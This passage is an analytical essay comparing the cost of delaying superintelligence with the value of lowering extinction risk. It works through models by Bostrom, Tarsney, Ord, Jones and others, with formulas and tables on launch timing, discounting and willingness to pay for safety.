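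Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model supplies a more exact argument, which Thorstad counts among the best. People in the model divide their labour between consumption goods, C, and safety, H. The danger is proportional to C^ε ÷ H^β, where the exponents measure how strongly consumption raises the danger and safety work lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that divides its labour in the best way devotes more and more of it to safety. The danger rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists fear most, rogue AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety technology may also be dangerous, since people who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And real societies do not divide their labour in the best way,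 because each country would rather leave the safety work to others.

In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is the most important argument for the question of delay, because the exchange rate depends on what ends the danger.

If wiser institutions would end the perils on the same date with or without AI, humanity faces the same danger whether or not it waits. The only loss from delay is then the years of benefit it removes, and the exchange rate between safety and delay is again in the millions of years. But if superintelligence is what would make the world safe, each year of delay exposes humanity to another year of background risk. The expected loss is then a share of the enormous future equal to that year's risk. People who expect AI to become humanity's guardian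 can use that expectation to answer Thorstad, but it also gives them a reason to hurry.

The strength of that reason depends on the background risk, which excludes the risk from AI because that is what people hope to lower by waiting. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and they settle on 1 in 22,000 after averaging the two lower estimates. For small risks, if the background risk is one in N per century, lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth a delay of about N years.

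| Background risk that AI would end, or that never ends | Delay worth one percentage point less AI risk |
|---|---|
| Pandemics, lowest estimate: 1 in 600,000 per century | 600,000 years |
| Pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill's average: 1 in 22,000 per century | 22,000 years |
| Pandemics, highest estimate: 1 in 50 per century | 50 years |
| 0.1 per cent a year | 10 years |
| Thorstad's pessimistic case: 20 per cent per century | between 4 and 5 years |

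The last row probably overstates the case for haste, because pessimists who give figures like 20 per cent usually attribute much of the danger to AI.

#### Predicting that far ahead

Tarsney includes a similar risk when he compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One is a public health programme, such as vitamin A supplements for children in poor countries, which he expects to yield 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work on preventing existential catastrophe. Later events could cancel the good this work does. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation it saved, or, if humanity had died out, a new intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events occur at a rate of h per year, the chance that the work's effect lasts at least t years is e^(−ht), which has the same form as a discount factor.

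He chooses figures that favour public health. He supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point, and calculates that a million dollars would raise it by two parts in a hundred trillion. Preventing catastrophe still does more good than public health if humanity goes on to settle the stars and h is below 0.000135 a year. If people stay on Earth, h must be below 0.000000012 for this to hold, which he considers very demanding.

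These thresholds matter less for a pause than for a donor. At h = 0.000135, where Tarsney's two uses of the money are equally good, reducing risk by one percentage point still justifies 74 years of delay. The donor has to weigh a minuscule chance of saving the future against children she can certainly help, while a government considering a pause weighs a much larger chance of saving the future against having the same future slightly later. It is therefore consistent to think that vitamin supplements are a better use of a donor's money than research on pathogens, and also that the world should take several extra years over superintelligence if this makes a catastrophe even a little less likely.

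Tarsney responds to worries about h by saying that nobody knows its value. He is fairly confident that it is below 1 in 100 a year, and he sees no clear reason to rule out a rate too small to matter for trillions of years. Under this uncertainty, the most optimistic possibilities dominate the expected duration of civilisation. Suppose that someone is 99 per cent sure that an annual risk of 0.1 per cent will last for ever, and assigns the remaining 1 per cent to a future in which civilisation faces almost no risk and lasts a billion years. The expected duration is 0.99 × 1,000 years plus 0.01 × 1 billion years, or about ten million years. A year's delay still loses only one year, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 100,000 years.

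But this rescue works by letting a 1 per cent possibility outweigh a 99 per cent one, and Tarsney is uneasy about relying on much smaller chances. He thinks the case for spending on the far future may depend on a combination of events with a probability of perhaps 10^−18. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting tiny chances of enormous benefits govern a decision, and they disagree about how to avoid it. Estimates of such chances also vary wildly. Tarsney gave at least one chance in a million to a future in which computers around every star run simulated minds, but an anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted that the evidence did not plainly settle the question.

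The charge of fanaticism has less force against the safety reply than against Tarsney's donor, because a pause that lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent has more than a tiny probability of making a difference. Only the estimate of the future's size might rely on tiny probabilities, and a person who ignores all of them can still put civilisation's expected duration in the thousands of years.

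### An end date that moves

Ord's work on advancing progress concerns what brings humanity's future to an end. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the whole future as the area under a curve showing how much value humanity realises at each moment. The area lost by delaying all progress by a year depends on whether the end of the curve moves too.

Suppose humanity has 100 years at one unit of value a year, followed by 1,000 years at ten units, for a total of 10,100. With a one-year delay, humanity spends 101 years at the lower level. If the end date is fixed, only 999 years remain at the higher level and the total is 10,091, a loss of nine. If the end also comes a year later, humanity keeps all 1,000 years at the higher level and has an extra year at the lower one, so the total is 10,101, a gain of one.

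Bostrom's calculation requires the future to end at a fixed time. The burning out of stars and the expansion of space set such an end, because neither depends on how quickly people invent things. But humanity may instead destroy itself with some technology that it reaches at a certain stage of development. Slower progress would then postpone the end as well as the benefits, so the annual loss from delay would be zero or slightly negative, and a reduction in risk would justify a delay of any length. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger if the end is not fixed.

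A pause in AI would delay only some kinds of progress, though, which limits how far Ord's second case applies. If companies stop improving AI while biologists carry on as before, the danger from engineered pathogens will arrive just as soon, perhaps without the AI that might have helped to contain it. A pause wouldn't change when asteroids arrive either. Only dangers that depend on AI, such as weapons that nobody could design without it, would be delayed along with the benefits. Someone who proposes a pause on AI alone should therefore count the background risks in the table above, except any that the pause also postpones.

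### What a catastrophe leaves behind

The last premise is that a catastrophe forfeits everything. It fails to some degree if something else of value comes after us, most obviously the AI that replaced us. Let k be the share of V that a catastrophe destroys. If the risk that remains after waiting is small, the break-even delay is k times what it was before. If AI successors would realise half the value of a human future, a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of up to five million years instead of ten million. If they would realise 99 per cent of it, the limit falls to 100,000 years. If they would do just as well as people, k is zero and no delay is justified on impersonal grounds.

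Some people, including Daniel Faggella, see this prospect as something to aim for. His podcast, The Trajectory, asks researchers and policymakers what should come after humanity and how to define and create a "worthy successor", according to the notes to its *Toby Ord* episode. The impersonal view gives him a good deal of support. Bostrom's larger count consists entirely of simulated minds, and Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants with comparable moral status, biological or not. People who rely on such numbers cannot dismiss an AI civilisation merely because it is artificial.

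Greaves and MacAskill say that once an AI system rules civilisation, the value of the world depends largely on its goals, and they do not conclude that any successor would be good enough. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, to use Bostrom's toy example, might settle the stars and use a huge workforce of other machines to make the paperclips. Whether this would be worth anything depends on whether the workers were conscious and, if so, how well their lives went. If they were unhappy, the outcome would be worse than empty space, so k would be above one and the reason for delay even stronger. Faggella's word "worthy" also implies that some successors would be unworthy. The possibility of good successors is therefore a reason for care in deciding what to build, and it weakens the case for waiting only to the extent that a careless project would produce good ones anyway.

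A related doubt is whether likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, finds three possible justifications for that idea inadequate. If many futures fall somewhere in between, catastrophes differ in how much value they destroy, and a single probability of doom doesn't measure that difference. A world controlled by an indifferent AI might retain a tenth of the value that people could have achieved, or nine-tenths, and k would differ between the two cases.

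Extinction without AI successors need not be final either. Tarsney allows that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, and he thinks the combined rate is no higher than one in a million a year. If a replacement appeared after a million years and did as well as we would have, extinction would amount to only a million-year delay, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10,000 years. But Greaves and MacAskill think the chance of humanity evolving again is tiny. Nobody has good evidence on the point. It matters less for AI than for plagues or asteroids, because a superintelligence that had wiped out humanity and was still running could stop any later species from taking our place.

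## What does delay cost if only people now alive count?

If only people now alive count, some people who stood to benefit from AI die during any delay, and later success can't make up for their loss. Bostrom discussed this in the fourth section of his 2003 paper, just after concluding that utilitarians who count all possible lives should put safety first.

Bostrom considers a utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist. She thinks extinction is bad only because it makes the lives of actual people worse. In practice, she can ignore people of the distant future because, as in the non-identity problem, our choices change who is born. What she should do depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to benefit from an advanced civilisation. If nobody could, extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote.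 Bostrom thought this would be a large disaster but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

But he doubted that anyone could rule the possibility out. Medicine might learn to halt ageing within decades, and technological forecasts have such a poor record that he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1 per cent. People might then live for billions of years with greatly expanded mental powers. Extra wealth does little for people who already have enough (he remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means), but it is far from clear that extra years would lose their value in the same way. If they would not, a 1 per cent chance of a billion years amounts to ten million years on average, and the 40 years hardly matter by comparison.

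If only people now alive count, a utilitarian has two aims that can conflict. She wants humanity to survive, and she wants people alive today to live long enough to receive the benefits. Bostrom concluded that she must balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them all, but he did not say where the balance lies. He tries to work it out in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

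### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He gives people now alive an average of 40 more years, from a world life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will lower everyone's mortality hazard, the chance of dying per year, to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and keep it there. That hazard is about 0.07 per cent, which means some 1,400 years of remaining life on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of x, launching raises life expectancy whenever

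(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

He calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill healthy young adults. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33 per cent. If the resulting 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold for raising quality-adjusted life expectancy would be 67 per cent.

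The 97 per cent is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not offer it as a policy. Near that threshold, people would be trading 40 years of ordinary life for about a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years. He doubts that many would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The figure also refers to the risk that AI kills everyone. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still.

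### The best date to launch

Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy, and Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research continues during the wait and lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying as before. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, m₀ the hazard before a successful launch (1 in 40) and m₁ the hazard after it (1 in 1,400). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is p₀ × e^(−st), where s = −ln(1 − g). A person alive today can then expect to live

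E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)) ÷ m₁

more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1 ÷ s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help and the best date is now.

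If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, s is 0.105 and m₀ + s is 0.130. Multiplying by p₀ gives 0.0261, and dividing by m₀ − m₁, which is 0.0243, gives 1.074. The natural logarithm of 1.074 is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

By then the risk is 18.6 per cent. Under the formula, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s), and the starting risk affects only how long that takes. At 18.6 per cent, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But one person in forty would die during that year, and about four in five of those who died would have survived the launch, so waiting would also reduce the average person's chance of survival by about two percentage points.

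The exact launch date matters little. Launching today gives 1,120 expected years of life (80 per cent of 1,400), and waiting eight months adds less than one year. On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, a reader re-ran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Such people would wait 11 years and still expect about a thousand years of life.

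The length of the best wait does not rise steadily with the pace of safety research. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best date is now, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 50 per cent a year it is 3.9 years, and at 99 per cent it is just under one, because the research is soon finished. Waits of decades come only from a very high starting risk together with slow progress. A risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year justifies 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years here, a misprint that the same reader spotted and the formula confirms.)

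### What a percentage point buys

The same assumptions determine how much delay a given reduction in risk makes up for. Suppose that the remaining risk is small. Reducing it by one percentage point gives each living person an extra 1 per cent chance of 1,400 years, or 14 years on average. Waiting a year gives each person a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch, an average loss of 35 years, but they also live through the year itself, so the net loss is 34. A reduction of one percentage point therefore makes up for a delay of 14 ÷ 34 of a year, or about five months.

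If success would bring only 60 years of life, one percentage point is worth 0.6 years. A year's wait costs 60 ÷ 40 years less the year lived, which is half a year, so one percentage point buys 1.2 years, or about 14 months. With a remaining risk of p, the delay that a reduction of r justifies is

d = r ÷ (m₀(1 − p) − m₁).

The higher the remaining risk, the less is lost by waiting, because people who die during the wait had less chance of benefiting anyway. In the 1,400-year case, if the remaining risk is 50 per cent, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a wait of up to ten months. At 97 per cent, the same threshold as in the now-or-never choice, nothing is lost by waiting.

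In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, a longer future justified a longer delay, because each lost year was a smaller share of it. A longer life after launch does not justify a longer delay. If success brought 10,000 years instead of 1,400, one percentage point of added chance of success would be worth 100 years and a year's wait would lose 249, so the added point would still justify a delay of only about five months. People who die during the delay lose all the years that success would have brought them, so the loss from waiting grows as fast as the gain from success.

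But the constant hazard overstates the loss of life during a short wait. A death rate of one in forty would mean 200 million deaths a year among the world's eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 per cent of living people. The average person can still have 40 years left because most deaths come in old age. People now alive will die at a low rate for the next decade or two and at a much higher rate later, and the constant hazard counts many of those later deaths too early.

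At the actual death rate, each person loses about ten years of life on average for every year of waiting, and cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a wait of about 17 months. The worked case changes far more. The risk at which people should launch falls from 18.6 per cent to about 7 per cent, allowing for the rise in their death rate as they age, and reaching that level takes about ten years instead of eight months.

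| Who counts, and what success brings them | Delay worth one percentage point less risk | Cut in risk that justifies a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| All possible people, on Bostrom's 2003 estimate | 10 million years | 2 in a billion |
| People now alive, 1,400 years, 1 in 40 dying each year | 5 months | 4.9 percentage points |
| People now alive, 60 years, 1 in 40 dying each year | 14 months | 1.7 percentage points |
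| People now alive, 1,400 years, today's death rate | 17 months | 1.4 percentage points |

The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work could therefore be worthwhile even for people who give no weight to future generations, but only if it lowers the risk by about a percentage point or more.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds considerations to the model one at a time. The table gives the best wait in five cases, and each column keeps the changes from the columns before it. All five cases use the hazard of 1 in 40, so the waits would generally be longer at today's death rate.

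| Risk today, and its yearly fall | Years of life only | With 3 per cent discounting | With life after launch twice as good | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent, falling by 10 per cent | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 20 per cent, falling by 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50 per cent, falling by 1 per cent | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
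| 50 per cent, falling by 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80 per cent, falling by 1 per cent | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Time discounting made delay far worse on the impersonal view, but it favours waiting if only people now alive count. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life count for only about 33 and 40 years count for about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice the ordinary life that a failed one would destroy, so the risk below which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. As a result, a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year justifies no wait without discounting and 29 years with it. When the remaining risk is small, though, cutting it by one percentage point justifies about five months of delay with or without discounting, because the quicker loss from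 delay and the smaller gain from success cancel out.

If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With 3 per cent discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good life would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below 34 per cent. Above that, some delay is better, because research raises people's chance of reaching that life by more than death and impatience reduce its value. If the improvement in quality is large enough, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, since impatient people dislike waiting for something much better. When life after the launch is twice as good, and a 50 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and 5.7 years at 5 per cent.

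To allow for risk aversion, Bostrom makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Drawing on studies in health economics, he makes the value of x years proportional to x^0.74, so doubling the length of a life raises its value by about 67 per cent. The last two columns of the table differ only in risk aversion, which lengthens every wait but adds less than two years in the two rows where the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

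Even in the risk-averse version of the model, the best launch date still carries a great deal of danger. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50 or 80 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, it is still about 21 per cent at launch. If it falls by half each year, it is about 4 per cent at launch. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, it is 48 per cent at launch. Waiting is less worthwhile when progress on safety is slow, because each year of delay reduces the risk so little. Critics have attacked the moral standpoint behind such results, and Bostrom himself notes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier date than others do.

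### Pausing late and briefly

So far Bostrom has assumed that superintelligence could be launched today and that safety improves at a steady pace. He next separates the time until someone can deploy it (Phase 1) from any deliberate pause after that (Phase 2). In Phase 1, researchers have only weaker systems to work on and don't yet know what the final design will be. In Phase 2, they can examine the real system, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. Amodei similarly argued that a pause in 2023 would have come too early for anyone to learn much from it.

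Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns. The risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. On these figures, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months. At the 5 per cent rate, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

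If superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, a starting risk of 20 per cent justifies a pause of about nine months, one of 50 per cent justifies 1.3 years, and one of 95 per cent justifies five years. Most of the pauses in his eight scenarios last between a few months and a couple of years.

These short pauses result largely from the schedule he chose. Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which the assumed rate of progress drops. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research would progress with a superintelligent system to study, or how soon that progress would slow. If the early burst of progress lasted longer, the best pause might too.

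Bostrom then lets people shorten Phase 1 as well. In the same five-year scenario, with a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan is to reach the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. People gain by getting there sooner because a year of research on the real system makes it much safer than a year of research without it. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

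Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, people who hurry through Phase 1 give up only the safety work they would have done in the time saved. The advice also depends on their being able to pause when Phase 1 ends, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

The best pause also depends on how many people die during it. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80 per cent, suppose that some other medical advance cut the hazard of dying to 1 in 1,400 just as Phase 2 began. The best pause would lengthen from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 if people also discounted the future at 1.5 per cent instead of 3. If the hazard instead doubled to 1 in 20, the best pause would shrink to 1.3 years.

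Even the prospect of a cure might make people willing to wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Medical progress without superintelligence, of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, would therefore also make their long delay less harmful to people now alive. Bostrom doesn't expect such progress soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials. He also thinks that if nearly superintelligent systems change death rates abruptly, they are more likely to raise them, by spreading biological weapons or setting off a major war.

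His last model adds safety tests. The developers do not know how dangerous their system is when Phase 2 begins, so they treat seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, they test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk is 50 per cent at the start and 40 per cent by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers their estimate to 24 per cent and a failure raises it to 64 per cent. They launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures, which they could not do if the launch date were fixed in advance.

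Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In one scenario it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. The overall gain in expected value never exceeds 4 per cent. Bostrom attributes this partly to having made the tests infrequent and insensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

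### Does the best date ever arrive?

Someone might object that a calculation that counts only people now alive can never lead to a launch. If people have 40 years left on average and the best wait is three years, then in three years the people alive will again have about 40 years left, and the best wait will again be three years.

In the basic model, the best launch date does not move as people wait, because the risk falls in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After three years the risk is 36 per cent, and the formula gives a further wait of 6.4 years. After 9.4 years the risk reaches 18.6 per cent, the threshold at which the wait ends. The threshold depends on the two hazards and the speed of safety research, all of which stay constant over time. Newborn children do not change it, since everyone in the model faces the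 same hazard. Discounting at a constant rate lowers the threshold but keeps it fixed.

If research does not lower the risk, and the risk is too high for launching now to be better than never launching, people now alive do best if superintelligence is never launched. Examples are a risk of 99 per cent, or a risk of 50 per cent with a 3 per cent discount rate.

The objection does apply to the risk-averse version if people keep redoing the calculation. That version gives most weight to the first years ahead, so people want to secure a little ordinary life before a launch that may kill them. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 1.9 years. After that wait the risk is still 49.9 per cent, and if people count only the years still ahead of them, the best wait is again about 1.9 years. They will keep postponing the launch unless they stick to their original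 plan.

Bostrom describes a similar weakness in a footnote. A swimmer who has decided to go in may balk at the cold water, and explaining this by ordinary discounting would take a rate of about 50 per cent a minute. People might likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrives. He thinks repeated postponement could happen even if no individual changed their mind. The people who control the launch might always be neither very old nor very sick, and gain by waiting for decades. After those decades, a new generation would be in charge, with its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and is more concerned about it where a single dominant developer or an international body controls the date.

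## Can the reply be made without counting future people?

In Bostrom's model of launch dates, waiting is often best even if only people now alive count. A simpler comparison, between the people now alive who would die during a delay and those a catastrophe would kill, also supports the reply.

### Counting deaths

About 8.3 billion people are alive, and by Bostrom's figure about 62 million of them die each year. A 0.75 per cent chance that everyone dies therefore means the same number of expected deaths. Suppose that AI would end all death on the day it arrived, which is a stronger assumption than the warning about delay needs. In a year's delay, 62 million people would then die whom AI would have saved, but the delay would save more lives than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A two-year pause would have to lower the risk by about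 1.5 points, for example from 10 per cent to 8.5.

This headcount treats all deaths as equal, but most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would kill people of every age. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) puts the average person's age at 38 and life expectancy at 70.5, so extinction would take 32.5 years from each person on average. Suppose AI cured the diseases people die of but did nothing about ageing, and everyone it saved gained ten more years. A year's delay would then lose 620 million years of life and extinction about 270 billion, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.23 percentage points would make up for the delay. If AI stopped ageing altogether, an 80-year-old would lose about as much by dying too soon as a child would, and the break-even cut in risk would go back up to 0.75 percentage points.

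AI would not prevent all these deaths at once, either. Drugs need trials, and hospitals take time to adopt them, so even a superintelligence launched tomorrow would come too late for most people who will die this year. But a slow start only spreads the deaths caused by delay over more years, without reducing their number. Suppose AI medicine prevents a tenth of deaths in its first year, two-tenths in its second, and so on until it prevents all of them in its tenth. If the launch comes a year late, medicine is one step behind in each of those ten years, which means 6.2 million more deaths a year and again 62 million in total.

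Delay does less harm if AI medicine can prevent only some deaths. If it would never prevent more than a third of them, a year's delay loses about 21 million lives, and reducing extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point makes up for it. The loss is smaller still if ordinary research would have found some of the cures during the wait.

### Paying for safety

Lewis wrote his post to challenge the common view that reducing the risk of extinction matters only to people who think it good to create happy lives. He counted 32.5 years of life at stake for each of the 7.6 billion people then alive, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and supposed that a billion dollars a year would cut it by a hundredth, to 0.99 per cent. Each billion would then save about 330,000 years of life. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he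 estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He judged this worse value than the best global health programmes but better than the extra healthcare that rich countries buy.

Readers of the post disputed the inputs more than the method. One supposed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and an extra billion dollars of safety research that cuts the risk to 9.9%. That works out to $125 per life saved, compared with $3,000 or more for a leading malaria charity. Another doubted that an average year of human life is good, and Lewis answered that most people call themselves happy in nearly every country with survey data. He also pointed out a limit of counting only people alive now. The same money does less good if it is spent ten years later, because some of those people will have died.

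Governments can make a similar calculation with the tools they already use for road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent of an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent of a full-scale nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and conclude that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

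They then price a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they think it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average that would save 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted over ten years at 7 per cent, the highest rate that federal guidance prescribes, they are worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, still exceeds the package's cost.

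These estimates are deliberately low. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better guess for the cut in risk. Also using the Department's main value for a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The weak point is the estimated cut in risk, which rests on their judgement.

They chose this approach because they think the longtermist argument would justify too much spending. A government that acted on it would tax living people heavily for tiny reductions in risk and would be voted out. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only about what their own safety is worth to them. Governments spend too little even by that standard, partly because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh discussed this problem and urged economists to adapt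 their methods to extinction risk.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches still larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those it threatened. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should pay $100,000, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying.

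In Jones's model, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction that strikes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. With no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

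So people who care only about the living have good reason to pay for safety, but it does not follow that they should accept a delay. Lewis listed the chance that survivors might enjoy extremely long and happy lives as one more reason to prevent extinction, and if money can prevent it, he is right. If prevention means waiting, the prospect of those lives is also a reason against it, because some people will die before they can have them. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive living people of cures and longer lives, and for AI they recommend research on safety and governance.

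Their method gives a familiar answer when applied to delay. They expect 6.45 per cent of Americans to die of other causes within ten years, or about 2.1 million a year. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's pause has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.65 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. The $7 million drops out because both sides are measured in lives.

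### How much risk is wealth worth?

Jones had earlier asked whether a society should use a dangerous AI at all. He put the question in a working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. He imagines a planner who wants the greatest total welfare. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Let v be the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year gains g and loses δ × v, so the planner should stop when

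v = g ÷ δ.

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Jones supposes growth of 10 per cent a year. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below 6, and the planner should never start. If the risk is 1 per cent, the planner should run the AI until v reaches 10. (Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".)

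People value their lives more as they grow richer, and how soon v reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, however rich people are. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, doubling today's consumption gives people half the gain they could get from unlimited wealth, and unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer, having run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, the risk is 2 per cent.

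Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. If running the AI carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction each year, the average American should not run it at all, but this person does best to run it for more than five years and accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

### Why longer lives change the answer

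Jones's second model allows AI to extend life as well. The risk comes only once, at the launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people die at a rate of 1 per cent a year, so they live for 100 years on average. The planner discounts at a further effective rate of 1 per cent. With γ at 2, and a year of life at today's consumption worth six units, the whole future without AI is worth 325 units. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, the future is worth about 342 units, and the planner should take the gamble if the risk is below 1 − 325 ÷ 342, or 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the future is worth 458 units, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent.

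| Value of γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth, half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it greatly. Extra money adds less and less to well-being, while an extra year of life is worth as much as a year that a catastrophe would take away. In this model, halving the death rate makes the discounted length of life a third longer, which alone justifies a risk of up to 25 per cent, however little people care about wealth.

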